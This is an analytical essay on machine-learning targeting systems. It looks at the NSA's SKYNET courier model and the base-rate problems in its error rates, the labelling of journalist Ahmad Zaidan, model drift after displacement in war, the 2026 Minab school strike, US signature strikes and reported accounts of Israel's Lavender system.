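The analysts began with seven identifiers that the agency attributed to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Each identifier paired a phone number with a SIM card's identity. The analysts wanted to find phones that "behave similarly" among about 55 million that the agency had seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except possibly Afghanistan. They reduced each phone's records to 80 features of its owner's routine, contacts and travel, rather than tracing calls outward from known suspects. The number of different masts a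 phone connected to was a useful feature because the couriers travelled more than most people.

The first detector averaged the couriers' profiles and looked for phones close to that average. To find half of the couriers, it had to flag at least 20% of other phones, which would belong to 11 million people if everyone had one phone.

The analysts then tried a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort phones by a series of tests on their features. Each tree is trained on a different random portion of the data, and the trees' votes are combined into a score. To test the forest, the analysts left out each of the seven couriers in turn, trained it to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked how highly it scored the one left out. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones drawn at random and assumed that all of their users were innocent.

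The forest flagged 180 of the 100,000 random phones, or 0.18%, at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier", removed landlines and other non-mobile numbers, and kept phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones in 100,000.

The results below come from the NSA slides. "Tasked" phones are those that the agency had already selected for surveillance.

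| Method | False alarm rate when half the couriers are missed | Mean reciprocal rank | Tasked phones in top 500 | Tasked phones in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Closeness to average courier | 20% or 43%, depending on features | 1/18,000 or 1/27,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with added examples | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

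### From false alarm rates to people

Applied to 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18% means about 99,000 wrong flags, and a rate of 0.008% means about 4,400. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the number of couriers, which the slides do not give. If there were 2,000, the forest would find 1,000 of them at this threshold. About 1% of flags would then be correct at the 0.18% rate, and about 18.5% at the 0.008% rate.

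| Couriers among 55 million phones | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 18.5% |
| 20,000 | 9.2% | 69% |

A false alarm rate of 0.008% means that the model wrongly flags 0.008% of people who are not couriers, not that 99.992% of the people it flags are couriers. With 2,000 couriers, 81.5% of the people flagged would not be couriers. This false discovery rate is roughly 10,000 times the false alarm rate, although both are calculated from the same 4,400 mistakes.

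Lavender's reported 10% error rate is also a false discovery rate, meaning the share of flags that are wrong. So is the share of EU passenger matches that reviewers rejected, which was at least five in six. Neither can be compared with a false positive rate of 0.008%, because that is a share of all the people who should not be flagged.

### How reliable are the two rates?

Seven couriers are too few to measure recall well. If a model finds four of seven, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 18% to 90%. With 2,000 couriers and 4,400 wrong flags, precision would then be between about 8% and 29%. The interval also assumes that the seven were a random sample of couriers, but they were the ones the agency already knew about. If some of them worked together or shared phones, the forest could have flagged a courier withheld from training because a close associate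 was in the training data, which would make the test too easy.

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in 2016, arguing that the agency's accuracy figures would be worthless if it had used the same records for training and testing, according to Popular Science. The analysts avoided this mistake with the couriers by leaving each one out of training in turn. But the slides mention only one set of 100,000 random phones, and do not make clear whether the analysts trained and tested on separate phones from that set. If they did not, the test phones had already been labelled innocent in training, and the forest would probably raise false alarms at a higher rate among the other 54.9 million than it did in the test.

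The calculation also assumed that none of the 100,000 randomly chosen phones belonged to couriers, which probably made the model look slightly worse than it was. If 2,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include three or four of them. About two of the eight "false alarms" might therefore have been correct, which would raise precision from 18.5% to about 23%.

The added examples are less reliable than the original seven. An intelligence report that contains the word "courier" may include the phone number of a courier's brother, or of someone an informant wrongly accused. Keeping only phones with "interesting" travel also built the analysts' theory of how couriers behave into the labels. A courier who travelled rarely or in an ordinary way would have dropped out of the added examples before training began.

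The average reciprocal rank of the hidden couriers fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 with these examples, which is worse, even though the false alarm rate improved. A courier's reciprocal rank is one divided by his position in the ranking, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1. The two measures can move in opposite directions because the false alarm rate at a 50% miss rate depends on the couriers in the middle of the ranking, while the average reciprocal rank depends mostly on those at the top.

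Suppose, as an invented example, that the first model ranked the best four couriers 2nd, 5th, 170th and 181st in their separate tests, the second ranked them 7th, 8th, 8th and 9th, and both ranked the other three couriers thousands of places lower. The average reciprocal ranks would be about 1/9.8 and 1/13.9. The fourth courier would rank below 180 innocent phones with the first model and below eight with the second. An analyst who could check only the top five phones in each test would find two couriers with the first model and none with the second. The closing slide gives the second model's false alarm rate alongside an average reciprocal rank of about 1/10, which only the first model achieved.

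### What counted as success

When the analysts ran the second model on all 55 million phones, they had no list of true couriers to check the results against, so they counted how many of the highest-scoring phones were already under surveillance. Six of the top 100 were, compared with 0.13 expected by chance, which is a 46-fold improvement according to the slides. Twenty-one of the top 500 were, and the analysts concluded that they were "on the right track".

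The model clearly did better than chance at finding phones that interested the agency, but not all of these phones belonged to couriers. The Intercept (2015) reported that the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, officers of Pakistan's own spy agency and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". If the chance figure of 0.13 in 100 applied to all 55 million phones, the agency would already have been watching about 70,000 of them, far more than any plausible number of couriers.

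The added training examples may have inflated the count of 21 hits. They came from the agency's own reports, and some of those phones were probably already under surveillance. The slides include no mention of removing these phones from the top 500, so some of the hits may be phones the model was trained on.

The other 479 phones in the top 500 could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or been flagged by mistake. The analysts reported that they had "discovered many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns". They therefore counted phones under surveillance as confirmation and could count the rest as discoveries. To learn how often the model was wrong, someone would have had to investigate a random sample of the 479 users, and no such check appears in the slides.

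Even a correct match would not settle the legal question, because "courier" describes a job rather than a legal status. Under the Red Cross's interpretation, a man who regularly carries attack orders to fighters probably has a continuous combat function, while one who carries a leader's letters to his family probably does not, even though both might make the same journeys.

### The journalist among the results

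One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he "works for Al Jazeera". Some later accounts suggest that his phone scored highest of all 55 million, but the slide shows only that it scored highest among those that had travelled to both cities.

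The score was probably not the reason the US government labeled him a member of al-Qaeda. The slide includes his number in a US database of suspected terrorists, so The Intercept inferred that the government already had a file on him. The slides give no evidence for the label, and US intelligence officials declined to explain it. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan's job as a journalist could explain the match. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages for broadcast, including one from a man with a half-covered face, so he may have had real contact with couriers. In letters found in his house after his death, bin Laden also treats Zaidan as a journalist. In one, he discusses a documentary that Zaidan was planning and tells his deputies not to get involved in how it was made. In another, he worries that someone might hide a tracking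 chip in a journalist's belongings.

The press freedom group CPJ (2015) warned that treating such reporting as evidence of terrorism could discourage journalists from doing it. Zaidan made a similar point in The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015). He said he had published every interview and lived openly in Islamabad, where American officials could have questioned him at any time. He also feared that someone else might kill him and let the United States take the blame.

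The public evidence suggests that the model correctly detected Zaidan's unusual travel and contacts but that he was not a courier. Only the government's file could show whether it had other grounds for suspecting him. His later career is not evidence that he worked for al-Qaeda. In August 2025 he became media adviser to Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa. Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Muslim Brotherhood, although Zaidan soon urged the group's Syrian branch to dissolve itself. He still held the post a year later (Eyon, 2026, *Presidential media adviser visits SANA on first anniversary of the Agency’s relaunch*).

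### A ranking or a strike list?

In 2016 a report by the technology site Ars Technica started a debate over whether SKYNET had killed innocent people. Ball told the site that the agency's method was "ridiculously optimistic". The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) attributed the problem to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a test without considering how rare the condition is. It assumed that people flagged by the model would be killed, and warned of thousands of wrongful killings.

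The calculation is sound, but it gives the number of wrong flags at one threshold, and the slides do not set that threshold as grounds for a strike. Popular Science noted that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat. The magazine put the number of people killed by US drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, a small fraction of the 99,000 wrong flags.

Jim Treinen, a vice president at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely used to advise human analysts, who would make the final decisions, "or at least I would hope so". A second set of leaked slides, published by The Intercept, supports his guess. The slides list the courier model alongside SIM swapping, airport visits and travel companions. A "human in the loop" then evaluates the travel reports and decides which to pursue.

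A ranking can be useful to analysts even if most of its top names are wrong. With 2,000 couriers among 55 million phones, a randomly chosen phone has about a 1 in 27,500 chance of belonging to a courier. At 18.5% precision, a flagged phone is about 5,000 times as likely to belong to one as a randomly chosen phone. An agency might reasonably open 5,400 files to find 1,000 couriers, but the list alone could not justify attacking anyone on it. The Reasoner acknowledged that the slides might show only a small part of the process.

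Critics could reply that metadata did contribute to killings. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other Snowden documents indicate that the United States often identified drone targets partly from phone records. However, Hayden was not talking about SKYNET, and no published document shows that its scores alone led to a strike. The second set of slides also does not show what happened after analysts reviewed a name, so it cannot rule out that a high score influenced a later decision.

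Zaidan tried to establish such a link in court. He and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued because they believed they were on the "Kill List", an informal name for people the government considers lawful to kill or capture (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion*). In 2018 the judge dismissed Zaidan's claim. The judge assumed that SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, but found it speculative that he was therefore on the Kill List. Zaidan had not alleged that the United States had targeted anyone else whom SKYNET identified. The judge let Kareem, who said he had survived five aerial bombings in Syria, continue his case, but an appeals court dismissed it in January 2021 (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

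The US National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable". Tunkelang, who quotes this passage in *NRC Report*, replied that every data mining technique produces false positives, and that the important question is whether it works better than the alternatives. A fair test would compare SKYNET with analysts who follow calls from known suspects, using the same number of staff. The slides compare it only with random choice and a simpler algorithm.

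### When does a narrower search help?

An agency can raise the base rate by scoring fewer people. Suppose it scores only phones that meet some condition, and that 80% of the 2,000 couriers' phones and 1% of all other phones meet it. The number of phones scored falls to about 550,000, and the base rate rises from 1 in 27,500 to about 1 in 345.

How much this improves precision depends on whether the condition adds information the model did not already have. The table uses a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 0.008% in the full population.

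| Phones searched | Couriers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 million | 1,000 | 4,400 | 18.5% |
| Only those meeting a condition unrelated to the model's results | 800 | 44 | 95% |
| Only those meeting a condition that every flagged phone already meets | 1,000 | 4,400 | 18.5% |

In the second row, the condition removes 99% of the wrong flags but also excludes 200 couriers. In the third row, the agency might restrict the search to frequent travellers when the model already flags only them. The base rate rises, but so does the false positive rate, because the remaining non-couriers are the ones the model is most likely to mistake for couriers. Someone who used the higher base rate in Bayes' rule but kept the old false positive rate would greatly overestimate precision.

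In early tests, the NSA's first detector could keep both its miss rate and its false alarm rate between 10% and 20%, but it did "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A false positive rate measured on one population can therefore be wrong for a narrower one, so the agency has to measure it again.

Police can narrow a search more effectively when they start with facts about a particular crime. If a witness establishes that one of 20 people in a building committed a robbery, the base rate is 1 in 20. The invented town's model, with its 5% false positive rate, would then have a precision of about 46%, compared with 1.6% when the base rate is 1 in 1,000. It would wrongly flag about one of the other 19 people on average. This calculation assumes that being in the building does not make the model more likely to flag an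 innocent person.

Contact with suspects is a less reliable way to narrow a search. The second set of SKYNET slides describes looking for travellers who were also "one or two hops" from a known suspect, meaning that they had called one or shared a contact with one. This would exclude many ordinary commuters with unusual routes, but not a reporter like Zaidan, who travelled and made his calls for work. Narrowing the search to people named in documents seized from al-Qaeda's leaders would not exclude him either, because bin Laden's letters named him.

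## What happens when behaviour changes after the model is trained?

The NSA's analysts tested their courier model on phone records they already held. The model's error rates would apply to later records only if couriers and everyone else kept behaving the same way. But in war, families flee their homes, and fighters drop habits they know an army is watching for.

### Three kinds of change

As before, x stands for a person's features and y for whether the person belongs to an armed group. A model learns from data with a joint distribution P(x, y), which is how often each combination of features and membership occurs. That distribution can change after training in three ways.

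A change in P(x), which statisticians call covariate shift, alters how common each pattern of features is. People with the same features are still as likely to be members, but the model now has to classify many patterns that were rare in its training data. Bad weather causes this problem for image-recognition software, since a tank in fog is still a tank but looks unlike most tanks in the training data. The Pentagon's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data from 2024 cited by Air Force Times. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time overall. Some of Maven's drop in bad weather probably occurred simply because a foggy image contains less information.

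A change in P(y) is a change in the base rate. Suppose an armed group in a town of 10,000 people grows from 100 fighters to 200, and the recruits behave just like the veterans. Everyone's odds of being a fighter roughly double, so a model that hasn't been updated since training gives scores that are too low, though it still ranks people in the right order.

A change in P(y|x), the chance of membership given the features, is concept drift. The same behaviour now goes with a different chance of being a fighter. Strictly, the recruitment drive also changes P(y|x), because Bayes' rule includes the base rate, but it does not affect the factor by which each feature multiplies the odds. Concept drift does the most damage when that factor changes. (Officials can also change P(y|x) by redefining who counts as a member, even if nobody's behaviour changes.)

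### A frozen model after mass displacement

In the same town, with its original 100 fighters, 30% of fighters and 3% of everyone else often change address before a war. This feature multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by ten, so a person who shows it has about a 9% chance of being one. Then bombing and evacuation orders drive most people from their homes, and 90% of both groups often change address. The correct factor is now 90/90, or one, so the feature no longer helps distinguish fighters from everyone else.

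The frozen model still multiplies the odds by ten. It gives 9,000 people a 9% chance of being a fighter when the true figure is 1%. Its scores add up to about 830 fighters in a town that has 100.

United Nations agencies estimated that about 1.9 million people in Gaza, around nine in ten residents, had to leave their homes during the war that began in October 2023, many of them several times. Address changes are a realistic feature for a model to use, since +972 Magazine reported that a book by the commander of Unit 8200 listed frequent changes among the signs that could raise a person's rating. The Israeli army has not disclosed whether its models used this feature during the war or whether staff adjusted it.

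The harm from the error depends on how an army uses the scores. If it always lists the 100 highest-scoring residents, the list may not change much, because nine in ten residents get the same increase and stay in the same order relative to one another. If it lists everyone above a fixed score, the list can grow enormously.

Suppose the model also uses a second feature, regular calls to known fighters, which 40% of fighters and 2% of others make. Making these calls multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by 20 and is independent of address changes. The army flags anyone who scores above 50%, which only people with both features do.

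| | Before the war | After displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 12 | 36 |
| Others flagged | 6 | 178 |
| Score of each flagged person | 67% | 67% |
| True precision | 67% | 17% |
| Recall | 12% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 0.06% | 1.8% |

An up-to-date model would score these people at 17%, based on their phone calls alone, and would flag nobody. The frozen model flags 214 people. It also finds three times as many fighters as it did before the war, so a commander who counted only the fighters it found would think it had improved.

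### Fighters who know what the army watches

Fighters can also change their behaviour on purpose. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer quoted by Air Force Times, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets are camouflaged. People can disguise their phone records too, for example by leaving the phone at home or lending it to a cousin.

Suppose that 30 fighters and 297 other people in a town often swap SIM cards. The fighters learn that the army watches for this, and all 30 stop. The others have no reason to know about it, and they keep swapping cards to get a better signal or cheaper rates. Someone who often swaps SIM cards used to have a 9% chance of being a fighter and now has no chance of being one, but the model has not been retrained, so it still gives them the same score.

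The civilians who still swap cards may now be in more danger. If the army wants a fixed number of names, other people take the fighters' places on the list. If it lowers the threshold to find the missing fighters, it also flags more civilians.

Keeping the criteria secret slows fighters' efforts to evade them. Features that determine legal status are hard to avoid even when everyone knows what they are. A rocket crew can change phones every week and hide its launcher, but if it stops handling rockets, it is no longer a rocket crew.

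### Can an army notice the change?

Input monitoring compares the features in recent records with those in the training data, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no labels, so it is quick and takes little effort. It would detect the displacement at once, because the share of residents who often change address jumps from about 3% to 90%.

In that case, the inputs alone are enough to show that the score is wrong. If 90% of the town shows a feature, seeing it can multiply the odds that someone is a fighter by no more than about 1.1, even if every fighter shows it. Staff who saw the 90% figure would know, without investigating anyone, that a factor of ten was impossible.

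The change in SIM card swapping is much harder to detect. When the 30 fighters stop swapping cards, the number of people who swap falls from 327 to 297 out of 10,000, a difference that could easily be chance. If 30 residents start swapping cards in the same month because a network keeps failing, the number stays at 327. Input monitoring of this feature then shows no change, although swapping cards no longer points to a fighter. The rarer the fighters are, the less their behaviour affects the totals.

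An army could also watch how many people the model flags. If recall r and the false positive rate f have stayed the same, the share of people flagged, q, gives the base rate:

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the displaced town, q rises from 0.18% to 2.1%. With the pre-war values of r and f, the formula gives a base rate of about 17%, or 1,700 fighters, when there are actually 100. The arithmetic is correct, but displacement changed both r and f. An analyst who assumed they had stayed the same would report a large recruitment drive that never took place.

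Error monitoring compares recent flags with the truth, so it can detect a change in meaning whatever the cause, but the truth is hard to establish. A large change can be detected with few checks. If investigators looked thoroughly into 20 randomly chosen people from the list of 214, they would find about 17 non-fighters, compared with about seven at the pre-war error rate. Reliably detecting a smaller change, such as a rise in the false discovery rate from 33% to 38%, would take roughly 700 checks, more than three times the number of people on the list.

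The labels from these checks must also be recent, so court verdicts usually come too late. The investigators need evidence other than the model's own features. If they confirm a suspicion because the man keeps moving house, which the model already counted against him, they repeat the model's mistake and record it as a correct prediction.

Checking flagged people also cannot reveal the fighters whom the model has stopped flagging. To find them, investigators would have to sample people the model did not flag, and in the displaced town about one in every 150 of those people would be a fighter.

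Retraining replaces the frozen weights with new ones learned from recent data. If the labels are good, this would quickly solve the displacement problem, because a feature found in 90% of both groups would get almost no weight. But retraining on bad labels passes the old model's mistakes to the new one, as in Chicago. If the army had already recorded the 214 flagged people as militants, the new model would learn from 178 civilians labelled as fighters.

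Even then, a retrained model is current only until people move again. In a war with repeated evacuations, an army may not have time between them to investigate enough people to retrain the model again.

### The school in Minab

Stored records also go out of date, even when no model is involved. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials count at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

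People soon began citing the strike as an example in arguments about AI targeting. The published evidence suggests that it resulted from an old record about a building, which is a different kind of failure from a classifier wrongly scoring a person as a militant.

The record was once accurate, because the school building used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off, the watchtowers were taken down and three public entrances were opened, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis that draws on press reports and satellite images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command,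 which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly used that label to set the coordinates.

An analyst had recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. This account comes from a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, which The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

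Three anonymous sources told CNN that the military's targeting software also contained more general alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). China's state news agency Xinhua gave more of CNN's findings in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026). Both the old database and its replacement marked information on Iranian targets as needing an update before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, so analysts first updated those that seemed most threatening, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for the school, were not updated.

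An alert based on a record's age is a crude form of drift detection, and if the sources are right, it worked. It could show that nobody had checked the record recently, but not that the building was now a school. Someone still had to check the building, and the commanders approved the targets before anyone had done so.

Whether a warning was general or specific also matters legally. Just Security argues that attacking a fixed site using data that was years out of date is hard to reconcile with the duty to verify. But it doubts that commanders could be liable for a war crime under the Rome Statute unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. CNN's sources describe warnings that the data was old, but the published accounts of those warnings do not report that any commander knew about the school.

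### Did AI play a part?

In March 2026, a Pentagon official said that Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. US forces used the system to help plan strikes on the first day of the war on Iran, which hit more than 1,000 targets.

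In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for the strike. They said the base would have come from a list the military had built up over decades, whereas AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) discusses the strike alongside two earlier ones in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021.

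A later account gives the software a larger role. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking. They also said some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays these claims and notes that Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired US general, gave his own assessment, saying he believed a person had made the final decision.

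All of these accounts depend on anonymous sources or outside opinion. In each of them, the record was wrong before any software used it, but they differ on how much Maven mattered afterwards. If Maven took its information from that record, it would have passed on the mistake even if it worked perfectly. It may still have contributed by presenting an old entry as a new recommendation, which staff then had little time to question. According to Bloomberg's sources, work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes.

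Software might also have caught the error. Albergotti points out that an internet search could have caught it, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps automatically and send any mismatch to a person for review. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, is more cautious in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He adds that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

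### The unpublished inquiry

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By 12 March the US military had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an anonymous US official cited by Michigan Public (2026). The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. Another official, quoted by Egypt Independent, attributed the delay since then to long-standing failures that needed further examination. But in July three sources told CNN that military leaders had still not ordered a standard review of the intelligence (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

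That month, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump had already said that "nobody did that on purpose". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Iran did not give the investigators the access they asked for, and US officials did not respond to their requests. A State Department official told CNN that the Trump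 administration did not consider the report credible.

Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold back the US findings until after the November midterm elections. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not released them.

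## Who decides what the category means while the system is in use?

An army can change who is on its target list without retraining the model, even if nobody's behaviour changes. It can apply a label such as "operative" more loosely, lower the threshold, or demand more targets than the current threshold produces. None of this requires machine learning. In the US drone campaign that began under President George W. Bush, officials wrote the criteria by hand and loosened them in similar ways.

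### Signature strikes

In a signature strike, the attacker knows only that a group of men shows behaviour or characteristics associated with militants, whereas in a "personality" strike the attacker knows who the target is. Steve Kappes, then deputy director of the CIA, had to explain signature strikes to President Obama, who had not heard of them. According to Newsweek, Kappes said the agency could see "a lot of military-age males down there" but did not necessarily know who they were. The standard for strikes in Pakistan had already fallen in the summer of 2008. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a Bush administration official recalled, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it."

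Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a US official's 2011 claim that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. Supporters could cite this figure, but without the number of other people killed, it does not show how often the signatures were right.

The fullest account of how officials applied the criteria is *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012), a New York Times report based on interviews with three dozen current and former Obama advisers. According to the report, State Department officials had complained that the CIA's signatures were too lax, and one senior official repeated a joke that the agency would think three men doing jumping jacks were a terrorist training camp.

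Officials also adjusted the criteria to fit particular cases. In 2009 the CIA worried that Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, did not qualify as a target because his group mainly attacked Pakistan's government and he posed no imminent threat to the United States. Pakistani officials wanted him dead. Obama and his advisers then found that he threatened American personnel in Pakistan, and a US strike killed him.

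In Yemen, Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes. Within two years the Defense Department could attack people there without knowing their names. It called these attacks Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes. Officials said the strikes required evidence of a threat to the United States and had tighter criteria than signature strikes, but they kept the details secret.

William Daley, Obama's chief of staff in 2011, described how a list can be repeatedly refilled from lower ranks. He asked whether one man's death meant that the driver who had been number 21 became number 20, and then asked, "At what point are you just filling the bucket with numbers?"

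### Counting the dead as combatants

Several administration officials told Becker and Shane that the government in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people found with a senior al-Qaeda operative were "probably up to no good". An official who disagreed called it "guilt by association" and said the agency counted corpses without really knowing who they were.

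Suppose a strike kills ten men, three of whom are fighters, and nobody investigates the other seven. If uninvestigated men are counted as combatants, the record shows ten combatants and no civilians, so the false discovery rate appears to be zero when it is really 70%. This counting rule reverses the presumption in Article 50 of Additional Protocol I that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The rule also hides the evidence that a signature is too loose.

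In *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller treated the reported rule as the administration's definition of "combatant" for signature strikes. But the Times described how officials classified people after killing them. Officials may have used a stricter test when choosing whom to attack. In 2013 the administration stated that it did not deem all military-aged males near a target to be combatants. This statement rejected an automatic rule but did not explain how officials counted a dead man they knew nothing about.

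### Which signatures are enough?

*'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013) analysed whether signature strikes were legal. Heller summarised his test in a lecture that the UCLA International Institute (2013) reported. An attacker must first ask whether the signature is legally sufficient, meaning that a person who really fits it is a lawful target, and then whether there is enough evidence that this particular person fits it. Under this test, a strike complies with the law of war only if the answer to both questions is yes.

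Heller counted at least 14 signatures that the United States had used, and discussed several of them.

| Signature | Heller's view |
|---|---|
| Transporting weapons | Sufficient, but merely being armed is not |
| Being in a known al-Qaeda compound | Sufficient, but a mainly civilian compound is a target only while in military use |
| Being a military-age man in an area of known terrorist activity | Never sufficient |
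| "Consorting" with known militants | Never sufficient |
| Travelling by truck in a group of armed men in an area al-Qaeda controls | Never sufficient |
| "Facilitating" terrorist activity | Depends on what counts as facilitating |

The three "never" cases are definition errors, although the UCLA International Institute describes them as failures of evidence. Better surveillance would not fix them, because a drone operator can be certain that a man is of military age and still know nothing that makes him a target. Even the first row is open to dispute, because under Melzer's guidance a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port keeps his protection from attack.

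"Facilitating" leaves the most room for interpretation. Heller would include guiding an armed group or supplying ammunition during fighting, but exclude recruitment, propaganda, financing, and giving fighters food or lodging. US officials also struggled with the word. At one video conference on names for the kill list, a participant asked, "If I open a gate and you drive through it, am I a facilitator?"

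Heller also doubted that the United States usually had enough evidence. To confirm that someone belongs to an armed group, analysts may have to follow him over time with intercepted communications and informants. But signature strikes mostly killed low- and middle-ranking militants, who rarely attract that much attention. The most controversial strikes also took place where the United States was unlikely to have intercepts or informants.

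### "Narco-terrorists" at sea

The US attacks on boats since September 2025 show that officials can move people from one legal category to another simply by relabelling them. Earlier that year, the Trump administration had designated several Latin American drug cartels and gangs as foreign terrorist organisations. US forces then began attacking boats that officials said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the eastern Pacific. The administration called the people on board "narco-terrorists" and told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with the cartels.

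A drug smuggler is ordinarily a criminal suspect. The US Coast Guard has long stopped suspected smuggling boats and arrested their crews, who can then contest the evidence in court. By calling the same people terrorists in an armed conflict, the administration treated them as targets it could kill without arrest or trial. The change in how they were treated does not depend on whether software helped find the boats.

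Designating a group as terrorist under US law does not make its members lawful targets under the law of war. There must be an armed conflict, which requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting, and the person attacked must have a continuous combat function or be taking a direct part in hostilities. The administration argued that the drugs kill Americans and that trafficking them amounts to an attack on the country. But cocaine on a boat harms someone only after others have landed, sold and used it, so carrying it does not meet Melzer's requirement of direct causation. If the profits pay for a cartel's weapons, the crew is helping finance the group, which Heller considers insufficient.

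### How Lavender reportedly worked

A learned model was reportedly part of the process in the Israeli system Lavender. The main account, *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand involvement with AI used to find people to attack.

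According to these sources, the first change was a policy decision. The army had previously used the term "human target" for senior militants whom it could kill at home even if civilians were around. After 7 October, it applied the term to every member of Hamas's military wing. This change did not in itself make civilians targets, because a junior fighter with a continuous combat function is also a lawful target. The risk to his family is a separate issue, governed by the rule of proportionality.

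But the list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, too many for officers to investigate individually. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war and did not know who they were. If so, the army needed the model to find the kind of militant for whom it had the fewest reliable labels.

Lavender reportedly analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every one of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from records of known members of the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The best-known features attributed to it, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200. The book describes a similar "target machine" but does not name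 Lavender, so it cannot establish which features Lavender used.

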